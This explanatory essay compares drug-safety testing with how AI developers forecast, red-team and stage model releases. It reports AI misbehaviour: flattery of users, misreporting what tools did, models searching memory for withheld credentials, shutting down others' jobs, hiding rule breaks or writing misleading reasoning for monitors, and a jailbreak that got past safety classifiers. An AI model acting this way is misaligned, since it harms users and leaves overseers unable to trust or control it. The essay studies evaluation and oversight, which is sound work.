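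Scannell and colleagues also want evaluators to give numerical estimates. An evaluator might estimate a test's correlation with results in patients at 0.7, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A rating of "4 out of 5" means different things to different people and doesn't show how unsure the evaluator is. An estimated correlation is also easier to challenge. When researchers repeat some laboratory tests, the two sets of results correlate at less than 0.7, so anyone who claimed that such a test correlated at 0.7 with results in patients would have to justify the claim.

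Ideally, experts would write down what a good test should achieve before anyone scores one. The consortium's guidelines for liver tests come close, but Scannell and colleagues note that they give little guidance on doses and don't specify how to judge whether a result matches a drug's known toxicity. Those are the gaps that left Ewart's team free to choose its own cut-off. (Scannell was a member of that team too.)

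The scorecards themselves need checking. Scannell and colleagues suggest designing a scorecard using records from half of a set of past projects, then checking whether it identifies the good tests in the other half. Until someone does this, a scorecard only organises expert opinions, which could all be wrong.

### Forecasting a model's faults before release

AI developers get their answers much sooner. A popular model has millions of conversations soon after release, so a developer can make a forecast and find out within weeks whether it was right. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published the most thorough attempt so far. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

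1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, have an AI grader count the cases, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
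5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime, invented facts, and false claims of having finished a task. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release. After the release, it improved the method and revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so the main forecasts were blind but were not finished until users already had the model.

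Across the 60 combinations of a fault and a release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The high correlation mainly shows that the method can tell common faults from rare ones, which is easy when the rates run from about one case per 100,000 replies to more than 300. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes every fault would stay as common as it was in GPT-5.2.

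Predicting change is harder and more useful. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the scores couldn't change. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

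But the simulation did not beat the no-change forecast overall. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least half, and on 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't know in advance which faults will change more, so it can't pick the better method for each. A no-change forecast also can't warn the developer that a fault will become more common.

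| Fault (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The no-change forecast would have missed that rise. The method did worst in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation underestimated the rate 21-fold and predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

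Calculator hacking is also the team's only example of the method finding something new. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search found it when they later ran the search on a simulated release of that model. But two releases later, the method's prediction of how common the fault would be was badly wrong.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users start having different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two by rerunning GPT-5.4 on real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. The users' messages came from the right period, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. Both runs used the same simulated environment, so the difference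 between them came from the change in conversations.

Differences between the test environment and the real service caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was using different software to generate the replies, which it has since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be much better, but the team hasn't yet published new ones to confirm this.

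The two errors can also cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate by luck. Suppose the simulated environment halves the rate of some fault, while a change in users' requests makes the forecast twice as high as it should be. The forecast will match the real rate until one of those conditions changes.

Most outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts of which of two models would do better on a given fault were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could learn something from these forecasts, but not enough to overrule a company that has better data. WildChat's conversations are also with older versions of ChatGPT,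 so the method may work less well for other companies' models.

These figures would not show errors that the AI graders make consistently, because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If they overlook a subtle deception before release, they will also overlook it afterwards, and the forecast will look accurate. Drug companies have the same problem when they check a cell test only against a mouse test that misses the same effects.

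### What both checks miss

The liver-chip study and deployment simulation both depend on observable outcomes. Ewart's team could use only drugs that had reached patients, and OpenAI can score its forecasts only for models that it releases. If the company held back a good model because of a wrong forecast, nobody would find out, just as nobody finds out when a toxicity test stops a good compound.

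Both teams also tested their methods on familiar cases. The 27 drugs were all small molecules, and Ewart and colleagues say the chip still needs testing on larger molecules such as antibodies. OpenAI's forecasts cover three closely related models from one company, released within a few months of each other, so the 60 results are far from independent. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not stay accurate if a new model can suddenly do much more than the last one. Old conversations contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do.

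Neither check is much use for rare harms. A chip with cells from two donors will probably miss a reaction that affects one patient in a million. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting the rates for this, but that works only if somebody can guess which conversations are risky.

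### How much a clean result can prove

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions that a safety evaluation must meet before anyone can draw conclusions about real use. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance ("statistical sufficiency"). The test questions must resemble what the model will meet after release ("distributional validity"). A pass must reflect a general property of the model, not just good answers to the test questions ("structural generalization").

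Deployment simulation does well on resemblance because its prompts come from real users. When the team switched to older, public conversations from WildChat, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when the resemblance is poorer. The liver-chip study is weaker on the other two conditions. Three harmless drugs are too few to establish the chip's specificity, and a cut-off chosen to fit 18 drugs might not work for other drugs.

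The sample-size condition has a simple formula. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful replies at some rate *p* or at only half that rate, and then sees no harmful replies to *n* prompts. If the prompts are independent, the clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by:

((1 − *p*/2) ÷ (1 − *p*))^*n*

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set of hostile requests called AdvBench.

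| Higher rate (*p*) | Shift in the odds from 520 clean replies | Clean replies needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times | about 460,000 |

A clean result is therefore good evidence about common faults but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The formula also somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that the prompts are independent. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, that assumption fails, and adding more prompts hardly helps.

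Kaur proposes using better tests instead of longer ones. A skilled team of attackers might, for example, break through a dangerous model's safeguards 90% of the time and a safe model's 10% of the time. If they try once and fail, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000, a passive list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to raise the odds as much. But if the team would also break a safe model 85% of the time, its failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold. Attackers' high success rate therefore doesn't show how informative their failures are, just as a toxicity test that rejects nearly everything gives little information about the compounds it rejects.

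These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team of attackers. To measure them, a developer would need a set of models it already knew to be dangerous or safe. It could create the dangerous ones by training models to misbehave, but it would also have to be sure that the ordinary ones were safe.

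## What does release in stages catch that earlier tests miss?

Some of a drug's dangers appear only when people take it, so doctors who run human trials look for them while few people have taken the drug and the doses are still low. AI companies have a similar aim when they release a model in stages, although they rarely say in advance what would make them stop.

### How human trials limit harm

Suppose the imaginary kidney pill is about to enter its first human trial. The company might recruit several groups of eight volunteers, with six in each group taking the pill and two a placebo. The first group takes one very small dose, and each later group takes a larger one. Before every increase, doctors check the previous group's blood tests, heart tracings and symptoms. Other groups then take the pill daily for a week or more, because a drug can build up in the body.

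After the TGN1412 trial in 2006, regulators changed how companies choose the first dose. TeGenero had set its first dose by reducing one that was harmless in monkeys. *Clinical development methodology for infusion-related reactions with monoclonal antibodies* describes the newer approach, which starts from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. That estimate still depends on laboratory work, so a dangerous dose could look inactive if the cells tested don't respond to the drug.

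Regulators also wanted volunteers to take a new drug one at a time. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*, an account of a meeting about the European Medicines Agency's rules, describes "sentinel dosing", in which one person takes the drug before the rest of the group. In the TGN1412 trial, waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five.

A sentinel reveals only reactions that are both fast and common. If a reaction affects one person in six, the first volunteer has an 83% chance of escaping it. Some reactions may also appear only after several doses. In 2016 a healthy man died in a French trial of the drug BIA 10-2474. He fell ill on his fifth day of taking it, so waiting a day after his first dose would not have revealed the danger. The other men in his group who were on the drug took another dose the morning after he went into hospital. *The Association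 for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* traces the first European guideline to the TGN1412 trial, and the guideline's 2017 revision to this death. The revision added advice on leaving gaps between volunteers in trials of repeated doses.

A stopping rule states in advance which results will halt a trial or prevent an increase in dose. Many cancer trials have used a simple rule that starts with three patients taking the same dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two or more of the first three have one, the increases stop.

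| Patients who would have a severe side effect at this dose | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

This rule makes many mistakes. A dose that seriously harms half of all patients still passes about one time in six, but each mistake exposes at most six people before the doctors review the results again.

Large trials usually have an independent monitoring board, whose members can see which patients are on the drug while the doctors treating them can't. Each time the board checks the results, it risks mistaking a chance difference for a real one. If it checks a useless but harmless drug five times and stops whenever the difference would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it has about a 14% chance of stopping the trial by mistake. Boards therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. In April 1989 the board of the CAST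 trial recommended stopping encainide and flecainide because more patients were dying on the drugs than on placebo. Many heart doctors had been so sure of such drugs that they considered it unethical to give patients a placebo. This is a good argument for leaving the decision to stop a trial to people who don't treat the patients or sell the drug.

### The rule of three

Even a perfectly run trial can miss a rare harm. If a harm affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*. This result is called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffers a harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3 in *n*.

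| People observed with no harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if a trial of 3,000 people finds no harm, the drug may still harm one person in 2,000. A trial of that size would miss a harm that rare about 22% of the time. If a million people then took the drug, about 500 would be harmed.

The rule assumes that doctors would recognise that the drug caused the harm. That is reasonable for a rare liver failure, but not for a heart attack in a 65-year-old, since heart attacks are common at that age without any drug.

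### Rofecoxib and other late discoveries

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. It relieved arthritis pain and caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking rofecoxib than among those taking the older drug naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that the difference arose because naproxen prevented heart attacks, not because rofecoxib caused them.

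Evidence of rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk came from a trial that Merck ran to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. In the trial, 2,586 people took either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck had withdrawn the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

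A short trial would have been unlikely to detect this. At those rates, a 12-week trial with 1,500 people in each group would have about five events on the drug and three on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Once the drug was in wide use, Graham and colleagues could examine the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan who had taken painkillers of this general type. Serious heart disease was about 59% more likely in people taking rofecoxib than in people taking celecoxib, a similar drug. But the patients' doctors had chosen the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The bowel trial had fewer than 3,000 people, but its evidence was more convincing because it had a placebo group.

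Rofecoxib was unusual mainly because so many people took it. *How safe are new drugs?* found that, of 528 drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, 22 (4.2%) later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons. Responses milder than withdrawal are far more common. Entwistle and colleagues cite research finding that about a third of new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, most often a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. Half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

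The share is higher still for cancer drugs that reached the market early through the FDA's accelerated approval scheme. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 such drugs (69%) had a later safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. Two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. Cancer drugs are often toxic anyway, so early approval may explain only part of the figure.

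These counts measure what regulators did, not how much harm the drugs caused. A closely watched drug will get more warnings than an equally dangerous one that nobody studies. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that antibody drugs received more warnings the longer they were on sale. It suggests that one reason is that trials before approval include too few patient-years to reveal every harm.

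### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of checks.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
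| Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly of help for malicious users | No test of sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off" |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups. It is the closest this process comes to a controlled trial, and it involved real users in real conversations. But OpenAI used the wrong measures: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so a flattering model can do well on all of these while giving worse advice. The ratings were a surrogate endpoint, like the count of extra heartbeats in the CAST trial.

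OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that trained this update, so training pushed the model towards answers that would do well on part of the later A/B test. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company initially assessed that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Terfenadine similarly seemed safe until patients took it with a drug that blocked its breakdown.

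The only warning came from the expert testers. Some were more worried about a change in tone, and they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good scores and the happy users, and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision. A vague feeling from a few employees is weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every such complaint might never release anything. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days to work out what the testers disliked.

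The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. No drug company could withdraw a product from its patients so quickly. But the update went from a small test to general use in two days, so wide release revealed the fault only after exposing a very large number of people to it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

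OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and A/B results are good. It also planned, in some cases, to add an optional "alpha" stage for volunteers. Volunteers who know they are testing a model may look for faults that ordinary users enjoy.

### What counts as a dose of AI?

Doctors can raise a drug's dose step by step, but the exposure from an AI model has at least four parts, which companies can change separately.

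| Part of the exposure | Low, for the office assistant | High, for the office assistant | Nearest equivalent in a drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 20 staff | A million customers | Number of patients |
| Permissions | Reads mail | Sends mail and pays refunds | Size of each dose |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Nobody checks until the end | Treatment at home instead of in a clinic |
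| Length of task | Ten steps | A whole night's work | Length of treatment |

Companies often use "gradual release" to mean giving a model to more users over time (the first row). Rare faults are easier to find with more users, but the company still doesn't learn how the model would behave if it had more power. For example, a million people could ask an assistant to summarise their mail, and the company still wouldn't know how it handles payments.

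Longer tasks are riskier even if nothing else changes. Suppose the assistant has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. The chance of at least one harmful action is 0.1% over ten steps and about 39% over 5,000. Real steps aren't independent, because one mistake can lead to the next, so a long task could be more or less risky than this.

A developer could borrow the structure of a dose-escalation trial. An AI assistant might begin by suggesting refunds for a person to make. If its first 300 suggestions are all correct, the rule of three says its error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. The developer could then let it pay refunds under £20 itself, and return it to suggesting refunds if it pays the wrong customer even once. At 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% error rate would mean 100 mistakes a month, which may be tolerable at £20 each but not at £2,000. If the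 developer raised the limit, removed the approvals and lengthened the tasks on the same day, it would have trouble telling which change had caused a new fault.

Testing an AI system with limited access is less informative than testing most drugs at a small dose. A drug's effects usually grow with the dose, so a mild reaction can warn of a severe one. An agent that can only read email has no chance to misuse a password, so its good record is weak evidence of what it would do with one.

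### Internal use comes first, and at a high dose

Employees of AI companies often use a new model for weeks before anyone outside does. They may give it more freedom than most later customers will, including long tasks and access to valuable code and powerful computers. In drug testing, by contrast, the first volunteers take the smallest dose.

Anthropic recognised this risk with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a new 24-hour review before employees could use it as an agent. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of test at once. They looked for hidden abilities, pressed the model to steal its own files, and replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. They found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February.

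The worst behaviour appeared afterwards, in internal use, where Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. One version published an employee's code on a public website against the employee's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single test job, shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Several versions searched a computer's memory for login credentials that the company had withheld from them. In a few cases, a model broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

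Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this. Its automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and the testers had restricted access to the model to a small group, which reduced the variety of work it did. The review lasted only a day, which encouraged the testers to look for the most obvious failures. The behaviour was also rare. Monitoring of coding sessions found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and by the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take about three million clean transcripts.

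Internal use revealed faults that the review had missed. Finding them depended on software that searched the transcripts, as well as on employees' complaints. Anthropic changed the training in response and says it has not seen the same severe behaviour in the final version. A small pilot with outside partners brought no reports of serious incidents.

Mythos Preview's good average behaviour may have increased exposure to its risks. Anthropic considered it its best-behaved model by almost every measure, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Employees trusted the model, so they gave it more access and checked it less often. In drug-testing terms, they raised the dose because the early results were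 good, without planning how far to raise it.

Anthropic then limited outside access to a group of organisations that maintain important software. It did this mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, not because of the incidents among its staff.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use is sometimes the last stage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agent work and producing data. The company had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory versions for its own research.

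By November the question had become more urgent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

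The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. But their account fits the incidents both companies have published.

Holding a model back protects the public from direct misuse, but the model can still cause harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". When a drug company abandons a compound after Phase 1, no more patients receive it, but an unreleased AI model may still write code for its developer's products and produce training data for its successors. A subtle fault could reach customers through either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test.

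Internal use also produces evidence that outsiders can't easily check. The company chooses the users, watches the results and decides whether to continue, without the kind of independent board that monitors a large drug trial. The company's own monitoring may also be getting weaker. According to Mills, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people checking.

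### Fable 5 and the missing stopping rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had hacking skills of the same class as Mythos Preview's, guarded by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Before the launch, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid search for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, and had found none. UK AISI had made some progress towards one in a short test.

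Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

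In Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work.

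The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic accepted more false alarms to reduce the risk of a false pass.

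If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension was probably a false alarm, since attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But the company had an interest in that conclusion, and the government didn't publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with it. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had conducted a review and that none was required. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, objected that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

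A cancer trial avoids much of this argument because its doctors define a severe side effect before the first patient takes the drug. Anthropic has since proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. The draft doesn't yet set the score at which a model should come off the market, so it lacks a complete stopping rule.

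### Why ordinary use is the easiest thing to test

Widening access is a very good way to find faults that occur in everyday conversations, because the new users resemble later ones, make varied requests that no test designer would think of, and soon become numerous. Williams and colleagues expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, or one in 33,000. By the rule of three, about 100,000 clean conversations would be enough to rule out a fault that common, provided the monitor could recognise it.

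Misuse is harder to catch in a staged release because the early users aren't a fair sample of the people who would attempt it. A company that gives a model to 50 vetted security teams and sees no crimes has learned almost nothing about how criminals would use it. The rate of misuse can also change suddenly, while the rule of three assumes a constant rate. A jailbreak may be unknown for months, then spread to thousands of people in a day once somebody posts it online. Attackers can also split a job into innocent-looking requests across many accounts. Anthropic began keeping business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to look for attacks spread over many requests. Skilled people paid to break the safeguards will usually reveal more about misuse than a larger number of ordinary users.

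Slow effects on society are even harder to detect. A chatbot might make some people lonelier over two years, or leave junior programmers less able to find their own mistakes. No single conversation would look wrong, and both problems are common among people who don't use chatbots. As with rofecoxib, researchers would need a comparison group and a long follow-up to detect the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence.

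A staged release could supply the comparison group if the company chose at random who got the model first. But people waiting for the model could use a rival's, and users affect non-users, for example when a student's AI-written essay changes how a teacher marks the whole class. The product also changes too quickly for a long comparison. The bowel trial that settled the question about rofecoxib followed patients on the same drug for up to three years, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

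## Where does the comparison between AI and drugs break down?

The FDA can make companies test drugs partly because the law lets it, and partly because a drug is a single molecule, a known company owns it, and doctors have spent decades learning how drugs injure people. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions that approval regulation relies on and asked whether the most capable AI models meet them. They thought the conditions might not exist yet but could develop later. Two years later, AI meets some of them better than others.

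### One product, one company

The kidney pill a patient takes contains the same compound the company gave its volunteers, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But further training can change an AI model's behaviour, and so can the software around it. GPT-4 Turbo failed a hacking test, then passed it when only its tools were improved. A regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the model, the model with its safeguards, or the office assistant that another company builds from it.

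Lawmakers also need a rule for which models are risky enough to regulate. *Certified Safe* proposes a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, and the EU's AI Act also uses one. But a model trained with less computation can be more dangerous if its developer used better methods, which *Certified Safe* lists as one of the main difficulties with its proposal. In June 2026 the US government chose a classified set of hacking tests instead. These tests measure danger more directly, but they cover only hacking, and outsiders can't judge whether the government's threshold is sensible.

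The companies are easier to identify. Training a leading model already cost more than $100 million in 2024, so few organisations can do it. Carpenter and Ezell think this would help a regulator, because it would have few companies to watch and each could afford a compliance department.

Keeping track of who has a dangerous ability gets harder over time, as methods improve and the same abilities get cheaper to build. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power can then run or modify the model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warned in July 2026 that today's hacking abilities and more dangerous biological and nuclear ones could be in openly available models within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If he is right, a regulator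 could find the makers of the most capable current models, but not everyone using models that were the most capable a year or two earlier.

### Harms without a track record

Toxicologists know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so companies measure liver enzymes in every trial, and doctors know what tends to follow when the levels rise. The list of possible harms is long but manageable, and most of them occur often enough to study statistically.

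Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined, measurable risks perhaps the greatest obstacle to drug-style approval for AI. They argue that nobody can assign probabilities to many of AI's possible harms, and that there may be others nobody has imagined. They compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, because nobody running them had imagined one.

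Since 2024, Williams and colleagues have forecast how often ChatGPT would misbehave, and UK AISI has counted how often agents took unapproved action in its hacking challenge. But there is still no such figure for how often a model would help someone start an epidemic.

Measuring the risk of misuse to the standard of a drug trial would be very expensive. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, applies the rule of three. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could draw a dangerous ability out of a model, a developer would need about 3,000 such groups to try and all fail. At $1 million a group, this would cost $3 billion, about 100 times the essay's figure for a Phase 3 trial. The test would also cover only one kind of misuse.

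The essay also separates safety from security. Drug trials test for harm to patients who take the drug as directed, not for ways someone might use it against other people. AI developers can learn from drug companies how to detect and record side effects, but they will have to look to other industries for lessons on deliberate misuse.

### Tests and development that outsiders can't see

A company can't easily run a secret drug trial in the United States. It needs the FDA's permission, and hospitals, ethics committees and statisticians all know about the trial. AI companies mostly test their models on their own computers and choose what to publish. Carpenter and Ezell describe four ways in which a regulator could end up with an incomplete picture:

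- The company doesn't show it all the tests.
- It sees all the tests, but they miss the dangerous behaviour.
- Somebody modifies the model after the decision.
- It never hears about the model at all.

Events in 2026 suggest that a company can also have an incomplete understanding of its own AI systems. OpenAI didn't understand the significance of its agents' forbidden internet access until July, so a regulator who questioned its managers in June would probably have learned little about it. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared only after the model had passed Anthropic's 24-hour review.

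Drug regulators also work with incomplete information. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Companies have much less reason to finish these studies quickly once the drug is on sale.

AI development is partly visible to outsiders. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, so the firms that rent out computing power could report large training runs to a regulator. They would find it harder to spot a small modification to a model, or to tell what a company's staff were doing with a finished but unreleased one. Unlike an abandoned drug, an unreleased model can still do harm, and thieves could steal it. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring developers to get permission before training, with further checks during training and before release.

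### Bystanders and shared responsibility

Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, with exceptions such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Volunteers in a drug trial have also agreed to the risk, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test.

A country's own rules also protect it less when harms cross borders. A dangerous pill approved by a foreign regulator mostly injures patients in that country, but people can use a dangerous model released by a foreign company against targets anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

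Every drug application has a sponsor, the company that submits the evidence and is responsible for it, even if another company discovered the molecule. With the office assistant, one company might train the model, another build the product, and a third connect it to a mailbox and a payment system. The third company's decision matters most to the risk of a wrong refund, but that company knows the least about the model and probably can't test it properly.

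Dividing up the work can also be a strength. The physician's essay praises drug development because it involves many independent parties, including outside laboratories, ethics committees, pharmacists and doctors. The two views can be reconciled by looking at each party's duties. A pharmacist has a defined legal duty and can lose a licence for neglecting it, whereas a company that builds an AI model into its payment system usually has no such duty to check the model, and neither does anyone else in the chain after the developer.

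### Few candidates, frequent changes and no recall

A drug company chooses among thousands of compounds, while an AI developer may have only one new model, which was very expensive to train. Three or four models are too few to calculate a test's predictive validity. Rejecting its only candidate would also set a developer back much more than rejecting one compound in a thousand sets back a drug company, so a developer whose model fails will usually retrain and retest it.

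Retesting creates a problem that drug screens mostly avoid. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, and each round of retraining changes the model's answers without removing the danger. If the results are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once in five attempts is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). This is a pessimistic case, because retraining may well remove the danger. But a regulator that saw only the final pass couldn't tell whether the model had been fixed or had passed by chance, so it would need to know about the earlier failures.

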